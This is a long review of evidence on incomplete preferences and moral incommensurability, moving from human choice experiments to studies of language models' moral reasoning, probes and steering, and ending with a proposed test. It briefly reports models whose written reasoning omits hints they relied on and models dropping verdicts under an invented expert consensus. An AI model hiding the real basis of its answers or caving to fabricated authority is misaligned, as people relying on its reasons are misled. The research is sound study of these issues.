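In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) looked for incomplete preferences by offering people bets on coloured balls. One urn held 100 red and black balls in a known proportion, and another held 100 in a proportion that nobody in the room knew. Drawing a ball of the participant's chosen colour paid €15. Participants made 21 choices between the urns, with the number of red balls in the known urn ranging from 100 to none in steps of five. Each time, they could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked for them.

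Each step is a small change to one option, so the design works like a small-improvement test. For someone betting on red, 45 red balls are better than 40. If she is indifferent between the unknown urn and the known urn with 40, she must prefer the known urn with 45. She should therefore say "indifferent" at most once.

Of the 55 participants, 20 failed a basic check, for example by turning down a certain win. Among the remaining 35, 48% chose "indifferent" at least twice, mostly in consecutive rows. Someone who thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn lies anywhere between 33% and 47% would do this, because she can't say whether a known chance of 35%, 40% or 45% is better than the unknown one.

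Two further experiments support this reading. When a guaranteed €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, 90% of participants chose "indifferent" at most once, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the repeated indifference. When the unknown urn's prize rose to €20, repeated indifference remained common and moved towards rows where the known urn had a better chance of winning, as expected if preferences are incomplete.

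Some people may like leaving a choice to chance. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), adds an experiment designed to distinguish this motive from incomplete preferences. Of the people with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked randomising, while the rest fitted both explanations. So roughly a quarter of all participants showed clear signs of incomplete preferences. Economists still disagree about the evidence. *Ranges of Randomization* lists the same study among those documenting a preference for randomising, while *Difficult Decisions* reports a separate experiment in which choices that broke the standard theory were usually incompatible with complete preferences of any common kind.

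Cettolin and Riedl describe an earlier experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, in which subjects put off choosing between gambles and sure amounts until a later session, even when waiting cost them a little. Paying to wait is better evidence that a choice is difficult than ticking a box, although a person may also pay because she likes to keep her options open.

The urn experiment provides little evidence about moral values. Both urns paid in euros, so participants had a common measure for the prizes and lacked only a probability, which they could have found by counting the balls.

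### Trading civilians against soldiers

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested whether people can weigh conflicting moral values against each other. Their 1,745 subjects read about a war that one country was certain to win. The winner could fight on with conventional weapons, which would kill only soldiers, or bomb civilians to end the war sooner with fewer deaths overall. In one scenario, the possible death tolls were six million soldiers and no civilians, four million soldiers and one million civilians, two million of each, or no soldiers and three million civilians. Subjects judged which option felt morally right in 21 scenarios with different numbers, then repeated the task with one detail changed, such as whether the soldiers had volunteered.

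If a subject weighs the two kinds of lives on one scale, she shouldn't choose outcome *a* when she could have had *b* or something better than *b*, and later choose *b* when she could have had *a* or something better than *a*. Economists call the general version of this rule the generalized axiom of revealed preference. The 21 scenarios allow up to 152 violations, and simulated subjects who answered at random had a median of 61.

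Depending on the version of the story, 71% to 78% of the subjects never broke the rule. 71% of subjects compromised at least once by choosing an option between the two extremes, and of these, 58% to 64% never broke the rule in a given version. When the researchers fitted a scale to the average answers, civilians had a weight of 0.61 and soldiers 0.39 if neither group had wanted the war. The civilians' weight rose to 0.80 if the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 if the civilians had supported the war.

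These results count against the psychologist Joshua Greene's view that the prohibition on harming bystanders acts as an absolute demand, which people cannot weigh against other values. Greene replied that his model allows for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer in *Reply to Greene* that the model cannot explain why the compromises were so consistent.

This is good evidence for a common measure, but only within one person and one kind of situation. Someone who always spares the civilians never breaks the rule, and neither does someone who always minimises deaths. 367 subjects gave the same extreme answer throughout. Two such people can both be coherent and still have no standard for settling which of them is right. Subjects also had no way to say that two outcomes were hard to rank, so a subject who found them incomparable but followed a steady rule would appear to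 have a complete ranking.

*Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, by Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ritov (2002), found that people judged consistently within a category of harm, such as physical injury, but inconsistently across categories, such as injury and financial loss. They attribute this to people comparing a case seen alone with others of the same kind, so a serious case of fraud may seem worse than a moderate injury until the two appear side by side. Guzmán and colleagues found more coherence, but their scenarios all traded the same two goods, so the findings are compatible. The 2002 result counts against the idea that people apply a single scale to every case. It doesn't show that the cases are incomparable, because the subjects could rank them once they saw them together.

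### What models do when they can decline

No published study appears to have run a small-improvement test on a language model's own choices. The closest is *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), which gave 24 models the extra answer options "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models first compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas.

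In the abstract comparisons, many models gave one of the two new answers between 48% and 100% of the time. In the dilemmas, some small Mistral models almost never chose an action, and Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, while Llama models mostly still picked a side. Forcing a choice had therefore hidden a lot of hesitation. Leaving out the hesitant answers to the abstract questions also made the models' stated values better predictors of their forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

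None of this shows that the options were incomparable. "Depends" is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, since the question doesn't specify whose secret is at stake. "Equal Preference" could mean an exact tie, an inability to rank, or a habit of staying neutral. Slightly improving one option would help distinguish these possibilities, but Mahajan and colleagues did not do this.

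A test of this kind would need to keep each comparison separate. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that adding a third investment portfolio that was strictly worse than one of the others shifted models' choices between the original two. Showing a model Grace, the improved Grace and Hugo together might therefore make it more likely to choose the improved Grace for a reason unrelated to Hugo. Attaching consequences to the answers would also help. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. A tester could use the same arrangement to penalize deferral, for example by assigning both tasks to a model that declines to choose.

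In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (August 2026) studied a similar-sounding but different question. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B information about other agents' preferences, then asked questions that this information sometimes left open. For example, if an agent has only said that it prefers *a* to both *b* and *c*, we can't tell how it ranks *b* against *c*.

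The models did much worse on the open questions, with accuracy close to zero in several settings. When comparing two bundles of items, all four models almost always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even against one with 20 items. On some questions about pairs, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake, declaring items incomparable when the answer did follow from the information given. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option helped Gemini but led Claude to choose it even when there was enough information. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) extends this work by examining whether the missing information matters to the decision, since an acceptable action may be available without it.

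These studies measure whether a model reasons correctly about someone else's incomplete preferences, so they don't show whether its own preferences are incomplete. They still give a reason to distrust a model when it calls two options incomparable, and to check that claim against its choices.

### Incomparable options without rival premises

If a chatbot passed every step of the test with Grace and Hugo, its options would be incomparable, or at least vaguely ranked, but there might still be no conflict between premises. The doctors might all accept one rule, that a patient has the stronger claim only if she is ahead on years gained or waiting time and not behind on the other. Grace is ahead on years and Hugo on waiting, so the rule ranks neither first. Three more months for Grace would make her claim stronger than it was before, but the rule still wouldn't rank her above Hugo. A chatbot that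 followed this rule would pass the test, even though the doctors all agree that the rule leaves the case open.

The small-improvement test can also miss incommensurable premises. A small improvement to disarmament or to rearmament would leave MacIntyre's pacifist and his opponent as sure as before, so a tester has to compare their premises to find their disagreement.

The test is still useful for a model whose answers vary. If a small improvement to one option makes the model consistently choose that option, the model was treating the two as nearly tied, and there may be no deeper conflict to explain. If it doesn't, the next step is to look at the reasons the model gives for each option.

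The result also affects which verdicts a model can justify. On one view of rational choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls maximization, an option is justified if no available option is better. If neither Grace nor Hugo has the stronger claim, a chatbot may recommend Grace on Monday and Hugo on Tuesday without contradicting itself, provided it says that the doctor may choose either. If it says that the doctor must choose Grace, its own comparisons don't support that verdict.

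Being permitted to choose either of two incomparable options can leave someone worse off after a series of choices. Someone choosing between a legal and a musical career could give up a slightly improved version of the legal career for the musical one, and later give up the musical one for the original legal career. Each swap was permissible, but she has ended up with a worse version of what she started with. The philosopher John Broome thinks this need not be irrational if she repudiates her earlier choice. A chatbot that doesn't remember its earlier conversations can't repudiate what it said in them, so if it advised her at each step, she would have to notice the loss herself.

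## Studies of the reasons models give and of their internal states

Two people who would spare a child for different reasons may give the same verdicts, so we have to look for their premises in the reasons they give. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral competence. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as the judgments of paid annotators. Only 33 asked the models for reasons.

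Snoswell and colleagues think reference answers are the wrong target, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would hold models to the standards we apply to one another: verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons, consistency across similar cases, and mistakes that others can make sense of. In their view, a reason is valuable only if the model would treat it as equally binding in similar cases. If a chatbot gives Ana the liver because she would gain more years, but ignores years gained when comparing the next two patients, the doctors can't rely on the reason it gave.

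Judging which verdicts are acceptable also requires a standard, which the two sides in MacIntyre's debates would dispute, but reasons at least show where the two sides disagree.

Some newer tests grade the reasoning itself. For the benchmark MoReBench (Chiu and colleagues, 2026), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how models reason about 1,000 dilemmas. According to Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Chiu and colleagues found that a model's size does not predict how well it reasons about morality, and that models favour particular ethical frameworks. A high score does not show whether a model argued from the same premises throughout, which Huang, Kwak and An tried to measure.

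### Following the framework from step to step

Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, 1,200 short scenarios from three collections. In Moral Stories, the model picks the more moral of two actions. In ETHICS, it makes yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an excuse is reasonable. In Social Chemistry 101, it rates an action on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. The prompt asked for four steps:

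1. Identify the key moral issue.
2. Consider the intentions and context.
3. Evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives.
4. Integrate the analysis into a final judgment.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each step and divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism. The last two base morality on agreement. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the test of an act is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. In David Gauthier's contractarianism, moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree to in a bargain. The framework with the most points was the leading one for that step.

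The leading framework changed between consecutive steps 57.7% of the time for GPT-5, 56.7% for Llama and 55.4% for Qwen. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept one framework through all four steps. Both results show more consistency than chance would produce. If the leader at each step were drawn at random from four frameworks (contractarianism never led a whole answer), it would change 75% of the time, and 1.6% of answers would keep the same one throughout.

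### What the scores measure

The number of switches depends heavily on how the scorer divides its points among the frameworks. An even split would give each framework 20 points, and the top framework's median score was only 35. The top framework received more than half the points in 8.1% of steps. When the lead is this small, a slight change in the mixture counts as a complete change of framework.

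Two of GPT-5's answers show that a small difference in scores can separate an unstable answer from a stable one. Huang and colleagues use an answer about a woman who receives a bonus after proving that she was not to blame for a mistake as an example of unstable reasoning. In its third step, utilitarianism scored 34 points, and deontology and virtue ethics scored 33 each. One of their examples of stable reasoning is an answer about a wife's angry words to her depressed husband. Deontology and utilitarianism tied in its last three steps, and the answer seems to count as stable only because the software awards ties to deontology.

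The prompt may also cause some of the switches. All three models turned towards utilitarianism at the third step, which asks for multiple perspectives. Describing how each person would fare is close to weighing consequences, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have encouraged this. An answer that leads with virtue ethics at every step except the third has two switches out of a possible three. On average, Llama favoured virtue ethics, and GPT-5 deontology, at every step except the third.

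When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to reason only as a contractarian, its leading framework, by the scorer's ratings, still changed 59% of the time, about as often as when it could choose freely. Either GPT-5 could not keep to this unusual theory or the scorer could not distinguish it from similar theories. Instructions to use only utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics worked much better, and the leading framework changed 6% to 11% of the time across the three models.

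To check the scorer, Huang and colleagues had three graduate research assistants divide the points for a sample of steps. They compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same proportions, and found an average of 0.859. High values are easy to reach on this measure. An assistant who gave every framework 20 points without reading anything would reach 0.89 against a split of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5.

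GPT-OSS-120B and the research assistants disagreed almost completely about whether the switches in framework were justified. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B whether each switch was logically justified and how confident it was, and turned its replies into a score from 0 to 1. The tested models averaged between 0.185 and 0.191, but nearly all of that average came from answers with no switch, which automatically scored 1. Answers with a switch must have averaged only about 0.01 to 0.03, so GPT-OSS-120B judged almost none of the switches justified. The research assistants, who had the same information, judged them justified 94.4% of the time.

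It is unclear whether the assistants' ratings or GPT-OSS-120B's are more reliable. The assistants may have been lenient. When they rated the coherence of whole answers from 0 to 100, 35 of their 90 ratings were exactly 80, and answers that kept one framework averaged 81.2, the same as those that switched most. GPT-OSS-120B gave lower coherence ratings to answers that switched, but it was instructed to. Huang and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from the human ratings whether readers fail to notice switching or the rating form was too crude to record it.

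### Forcing the model to use one framework

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues tested a hypothesis they credit to MacIntyre, that a model judges better when it commits to one framework. They gave six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, 100 scenarios in four conditions. The models either followed a set of steps or answered in free form, and either chose their own frameworks or were assigned one. For the assigned conditions, the researchers tried all five frameworks in turn and averaged the results. The table shows how often the models' judgments agreed with the labels in the collections.

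| | Own choice of frameworks | One required framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning in steps** | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| **Free-form answer** | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Requiring the models to use one framework lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4% when they reasoned in steps, and made almost no difference when they did not. The models followed the requirement, as the required framework was the main one in about 96% of their answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that drawing on several frameworks in an organised way improves moral judgment.

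The averaging weakens this conclusion because it includes frameworks that suit a scenario badly, and so doesn't show how well a model would do with the most suitable one. The experiment also used only 100 scenarios, and the pattern held in five of the six models.

The result doesn't refute MacIntyre either. Accuracy here measures only agreement with the people who labelled the scenarios. MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* that rival premises lack a common standard, which doesn't imply that people with one framework will agree with a set of labels more often. If anything, his view implies the opposite. He thinks modern people argue from fragments of several traditions. If so, the labellers did too, and a model that mixes fragments should match them better than a strict Kantian would.

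A required framework can still help testers who, like Nokhiz and colleagues, are looking for contradictions, because the answers don't have to match anyone's labels.

### Rival premises or ordinary weighing?

A model that changes frameworks in the middle of an answer might be moving between premises that no standard can rank, or it might be considering several things before deciding, as thoughtful people do. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of telling these apart with two models that both conclude a doctor may break a patient's confidence to prevent harm. One model weighs the consequences at every step. The other starts from the doctor's duty to keep secrets, turns to questions of character and ends with costs and benefits.

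The second model's premises need not conflict, because the duty to keep secrets and the prevention of harm may each be a reason too weak to prove a verdict alone. Most of the steps Huang and colleagues print give reasons of this kind. For example, GPT-5 considers whether a famous singer ought to offer all fans half-price tickets. It mentions generosity towards the fans and the crew's wages, then concludes that the singer has no such obligation. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept everything in that answer.

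The Moral Stories results are the best evidence that switching frameworks doesn't indicate a conflict. Each scenario in that collection offers one action meant to be moral and one meant to be immoral. In one scenario, a father who wants to protect his children can install cameras or an electric fence that might shock them. In a pilot study, six OpenAI models chose the moral action every time. Yet in the main study, between 76% and 84% of the answers to these scenarios switched frameworks. If models switch this often when every framework recommends the cameras, switching is a poor indicator of whether their premises conflict.

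To distinguish weighing from rival premises, a tester could take the premises from each step of the argument and ask which verdict they support by themselves. If they all support the same verdict, nothing needs ranking in that case. If they support opposite verdicts, the tester can look for the reason that decided between them. For example, the second model might write that a doctor may break confidentiality when someone's life is in danger. The tester could then change the danger from death to embarrassment, or make the secret more damaging to the patient, and see whether the model still applies that reason.

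A model that weighs considerations should respond to these changes in a regular way, even if it can't state its rule. A model with rival premises might instead write in one answer that a doctor must never reveal a secret, and in another that a doctor must always do whatever prevents the most harm. Either premise would settle the case and leave no room for the other. If the model never explains why one premise gives way to the other, the two may be incommensurable. Testing this would require checking them against what people who hold those premises accept.

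### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

The tests described so far do not check whether a model's written reasons are the ones that produced its answer. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. (Huang and colleagues instead use "faithfulness" to mean their score for justified switches.) None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed checked whether a model's verdicts rested on its justifications.

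Research outside ethics suggests that the reasons models give may not be what led to their answers. Huang and colleagues cite *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues put hints to the answers in their questions. When a model relied on a hint, its written reasoning usually didn't mention it. Similarly, a model strongly biased towards the word "no" could answer no to a moral question and then write a valid Kantian argument for that answer. Anyone who used the argument's premises to predict the model's next verdict would be misled.

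In the pilot study, GPT-4o-mini rated the ethical soundness of each reasoning step from 0 to 100, and all six models averaged above 80. Their accuracy ranged from 100% on Moral Stories to about 31% on Social Chemistry 101, where random guessing would score 20%. The low score on Social Chemistry 101 may partly reflect how hard it is to match a five-point scale exactly. The soundness ratings did not predict which verdicts would match the labels, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the models sound ethical whether or not their final answers are correct.

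They also tested how easily they could talk Llama and Qwen out of 40 verdicts, half from answers that kept one framework and half from answers that switched. They challenged each verdict three times, once by claiming that another choice had the best results in most similar cases, once by inventing a consensus of ethicists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, and once by appealing to the suffering of those affected.

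The models changed or modified their verdicts in 88.3% of attempts when the original answer had switched frameworks, and in 68.3% when it had kept one. The difference was largest for the argument about results, which worked 80% of the time on answers that had switched and 40% on the others. The invented consensus worked 95% of the time even when the answer had kept one framework. Deferring to experts can be reasonable, but someone who gives up "lying is always wrong" as soon as she hears that some professors disagree was not relying heavily on that premise.

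Huang and colleagues calculate that the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015), but they treat the 120 attempts as independent. Three attempts share each original answer, so the true uncertainty is greater. Answers that keep one framework may also have premises that support their verdicts better, or they may concern easier cases.

Asking for the reasons before the verdict, as the four-step prompt does, doesn't guarantee that the reasons are faithful. GPT-5 can reason privately before it writes anything, so it may already have reached a verdict when it begins the first step. A tester could check more directly by changing a premise in a model's written argument, such as replacing "doctors must never reveal secrets" with "doctors must prevent harm where they can", and letting the model finish. If the verdict changes, the premise influenced it. If the model reaches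 the same verdict by a different argument, the tester should look for another cause.

Unfaithful reasons can still contradict a model's verdict in the same conversation, but reasons that play no part in producing verdicts can't explain why those verdicts vary.

### Reading a model's activations

Some researchers look inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something about the text from these numbers. The usual kind calculates a probability:

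P = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w contains a weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns the weighted sum plus b into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers adjust w and b on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read, but the model may not use it when it answers.

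Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict how the scorer had divided its 100 points, this time with five outputs instead of one. They compared the probes with a baseline that used only which of the four steps the text came from. At the best layer, the probes' error was 22.2% lower than the baseline's in Llama and 16.8% lower in Qwen, so the activations contain some information about a step's framework beyond its place in the answer, though not much. A probe trained on one model and applied to the other did worse than the baseline, so the two models don't seem to store this information in the same way.

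The researchers then tried to change how the models reasoned by steering them, which means adding a direction to their activations while they wrote. Before steering, answers that kept to one framework were slightly more accurate than the others in both models. Steering increased this advantage in Qwen and removed it in Llama. Because the experiment covered only two models and the effects were opposite, it doesn't show how keeping to one framework affects accuracy.

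### Probes for deontology and utilitarianism

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) asked whether models represent ethical frameworks separately or reduce them to a single distinction between acceptable and unacceptable. They studied six open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen-2.5. Their scenarios came from ETHICS, which has separate sections for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality.

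They trained a probe on each section and tested it on the others. If a model had one general signal for "unacceptable", a probe that learned it from one section should work about equally well on the rest. But accuracy varied. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe was right 67% of the time on virtue scenarios, while the commonsense probe was right only 51% of the time on justice, which is about chance. The probes usually remained confident when they failed. In both the 7-billion and the 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, the virtue section was unlike the others.

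Xu and colleagues then looked for scenarios in which the deontology and utilitarianism probes disagreed. Let p_d and p_u be the probabilities that the two probes give. Each probe's confidence is twice its distance from an even chance, so c_d = 2|p_d − 0.5|, and likewise for c_u. The conflict score is:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

A high score requires two confident probes on opposite sides. If the deontology probe gives 0.95 and the utilitarianism probe gives 0.10, their confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, and the score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If the utilitarianism probe gives 0.45 instead, it barely leans either way, and the score drops to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

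To test whether conflict went with unstable answers, the researchers took scenarios with conflict scores in the top and bottom quarters and had a model answer each one ten times at a temperature of 1.2. Answers varied more when the conflict score was high, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B.

These correlations fit the idea that inconsistent verdicts come from rival premises inside the model, but they are modest, and comparing only the two extreme quarters tends to exaggerate them. For Mistral and Llama, they are based on only 62 scenarios each. Xu and colleagues point out that they did not control for difficulty. A confusing scenario might make both probes unreliable and the model's answers vary, without one causing the other.

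After submitting the paper, the researchers ran further checks that weakened their own interpretation. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions agreed poorly, so the probes had partly learned the wording of each section of ETHICS. Steering the models along the directions the probes had found changed whether the models preferred answer A or answer B, but did not make their ethical judgments more accurate.

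### Do models represent "wrong" alike across frameworks?

The uneven transfer might seem to show that "wrong" means something different to a model in each framework, so that its opposite verdicts merely equivocate. But the five sections of ETHICS don't ask the same question. Xu and colleagues worded their prompts to suit each one:

| Section | Question in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Deontology | Should this scenario occur? |
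| Utilitarianism | Which is preferable? |
| Virtue | Does this behavior reflect this trait? |
| Justice | Is this scenario just? |
| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? |

The virtue question asks whether a behaviour shows a given trait, not whether the behaviour is acceptable, so "yes" is the right answer if the behaviour is cruel and the trait is cruelty. A probe that has learned to recognise acceptable behaviour should fail on this question, even in a model with one clear idea of wrongness. For utilitarianism, the correct label records whether the better of two scenarios is option A or option B. The utilitarianism and deontology probes might therefore disagree partly because the utilitarianism probe tracks option letters, which would fit the finding that steering changed the models' preference between A and B.

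*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies three OLMo models that had not been trained to act as assistants. It divides morality into six concerns from Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones that matched them in length, structure and topic.

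The weights w of a trained probe define a direction in the space of activations, and two directions at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0. The directions for the six moral concerns had an average similarity of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for matched probes for concepts unrelated to morality. So the models represent the six concerns as partly overlapping. The way the directions grouped showed no sign of the theory's distinction between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that bind groups, but with only six concerns the test was too weak to rule it out.

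The shared part of these directions might represent "wrong" or just as easily "this sentence is about morality", since the comparison was always with neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson also leaves open whether the shared part is just emotional charge. Each direction comes from only 64 training sentences, and even the smallest model has 2,048 activations per layer. Many directions would therefore separate the sentences equally well.

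The same study examined dilemmas between two concerns, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. The direction for a type of dilemma lay partly in the plane of its two concerns, but most of it lay outside. The part in the plane was 2.7 times as large as for mismatched pairs. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the tension between the two concerns rather than a judgment that has already resolved it. However, the probes only had to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they may have detected something else dilemmas share, such as high stakes.

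None of these studies tests a model on the same act and the same question under different frameworks. To do this, researchers could describe an act, such as breaking a promise in order to help several strangers, and ask the model whether it is wrong by Kant's standard and whether it is wrong by a utilitarian's. They could then train a probe on the Kantian verdicts and test whether it predicts the utilitarian ones, including cases where the two differ. If it succeeded with reworded scenarios and shuffled answer letters, the model would be representing wrongness in much the same way under either theory.

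That result would count against the idea that the model gives opposite verdicts merely because it uses "wrong" in two senses, but it wouldn't give us a way to rank the theories. Similarly, two courts can record convictions on the same form while applying different laws, and a reader can't tell from the form which law is better.

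## What a test for incommensurable premises would look like

A tester would have to examine verdicts, premises and standards together to distinguish two rival laws from one law badly applied. No published test of language models appears to do this. Allan McCay comes closest, arguing that incommensurability may limit what AI can do well in areas such as legal work, where decisions often trade justice against efficiency. His online post *An incommensurability benchmark* asks how to measure whether models are getting better at such decisions, and mentions "a sort of Turing Test of incommensurability" that he proposed in a 2025 article.

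*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that no study has shown that language models can identify options as incommensurable, even if the models sometimes call a choice hard. Suppose one rule is to get as many apples as possible and another is to get as many oranges as possible. The first rule favors three apples and four oranges over one apple and seven oranges, and the second favors the reverse. This conflict doesn't show that the two bundles can't be ranked, since a shopper could rank them by price.

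Both authors write about options that are hard to rank. A test for incommensurable premises has to cover the arguments behind the verdicts, and the six steps below are a proposed test. Nobody has run all six together, and the figures in the worked example are invented.

### Step 1: Sample the answers and measure the noise

Vera's dying father asks her whether her brother Leon has forgiven him for an old quarrel. Leon hasn't, and says he never will. May Vera tell her father that Leon has?

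The tester asks a chatbot this question 100 times, each time in a new conversation, and requests an argument followed by a verdict of "permissible" or "wrong". In the example, the verdict on the lie is "permissible" in 56 answers and "wrong" in 44.

Some of that variation may have nothing to do with morality, so the tester also asks two factual questions. The first, whether Leon has forgiven his father, is answered in the story. If the chatbot gets this wrong in five conversations out of 100, misreading may account for a few of its moral verdicts too. For the second, the tester picks a question that splits the chatbot's answers about as evenly as Vera's lie does, such as which of two similar cities had more residents in 1950. The later steps use this city question as an example of a dispute with a known standard.

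As well as repeating the original wording, the tester should tell the story from the father's side and from Leon's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 37.9% of their Reddit dilemmas kept the same verdict through small edits but flipped when the point of view changed. The tester should analyse each version separately before combining the results, because a difference between versions could otherwise look like a difference between premises.

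### Step 2: Sort the arguments into premise families

A premise family is a group of arguments that start from the same kind of moral premise. For lying, there could be two families. Arguments in the duty family start from the premise that lying is wrong in itself, while arguments in the welfare family defend lies that prevent harm.

The people who sort the arguments must not see the verdicts. If they do, they may put every argument that permits the lie in the welfare family and every argument that forbids it in the duty family, and the families will then predict the verdicts perfectly only because the sorters used the verdicts. So before the sorting, the tester removes the last line of each answer and any other sentence that reveals the verdict.

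Suppose the sorters produce this table:

| | Permit the lie | Forbid the lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Welfare** | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| **Duty** | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| **All answers** | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The formula 2p(1 − p), where p is now the share of answers that permit the lie, again gives the probability that two random answers disagree:

- all answers: 2 × 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.49
- within the welfare family: 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.08
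- within the duty family: 2 × 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.27
- average within a family: (0.08 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.17

Two answers from the same family therefore disagree about a third as often as two answers from the whole set. The gap between the families accounts for the remaining 0.32, which is twice the variance of their permission rates. (The rates are 0.96 and 0.16, each 0.40 from the average, so the variance is 0.16.) If the sorters had divided the answers at random, about 56% of the answers in each family would have permitted the lie, and the average disagreement within families would have stayed close to 0.49.

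The drop from 0.49 to 0.17 shows that the kind of premise is correlated with the verdict, but not that the premises are incommensurable. The city question could produce the same pattern if some answers counted only residents inside the city limits and others included the suburbs. Telling the chatbot which count was meant would be enough to resolve that disagreement.

Sorting is hard to do reliably. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each moral explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. They measured agreement between two sets of labels by dividing the number of values in both sets by the number in either. Gemini's labels scored 0.53 against a human judge's and only 0.64 against its own from another run. Two broad families should be easier to tell apart than 48 values, but the tester should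 still have several people sort the same answers and report how often they agree.

Another way is to sort the scenarios instead of the arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) took 145 scenarios on which models answered consistently and grouped them under 11 moral principles, such as "Do not break the law", according to the action the models chose. Sorting by chosen action wouldn't be enough here, because arguments from either family can forbid the lie.

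The tester also has to add any premise that an argument takes for granted, then check that the argument is valid. The ten answers whose verdicts differ from most of their family's deserve the most attention. A welfare argument against the lie may be valid with the added premise that the father would find out. A duty argument for allowing the lie may start from a different duty, such as a child's duty to comfort a parent, in which case the sorters may need a third family. If an argument still doesn't support its verdict, the tester records a reasoning error and leaves the argument out of later steps.

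Another model could help with this check, but its judgments would need checking too. RIET Lab built a small benchmark of whether models can reason from a moral principle to a verdict. Twelve leading models scored poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that the required output format and the framing of the task caused much of the failure. A checker that must answer in a rigid format might therefore reject valid arguments.

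### Step 3: Ask about each premise away from the case

A chatbot may use a premise in Vera's case without accepting it anywhere else. So the tester asks about the premises by themselves, in new conversations: "Is lying always wrong?" and "Should we always do whatever causes the least suffering?" Each question needs several wordings, including opposite ones such as "Is lying sometimes permissible?", to detect a bias towards answering "no".

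If the chatbot accepts both premises in one conversation, and agrees that the lie would cause the least suffering, it has contradicted itself. If it accepts only weaker premises, such as "lying is usually wrong" and "suffering matters", the question is how it weighs them. If it rejects both whenever it sees them alone, they probably had little influence on its verdicts.

The test also has to check whether the chatbot's judgments of particular cases match the premises it agrees with. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found gaps between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments and called them moral hypocrisy. The tester could present ten other lies and count how many the chatbot condemns. If it agrees that all lying is wrong but permits six of the ten, it doesn't rely on that premise.

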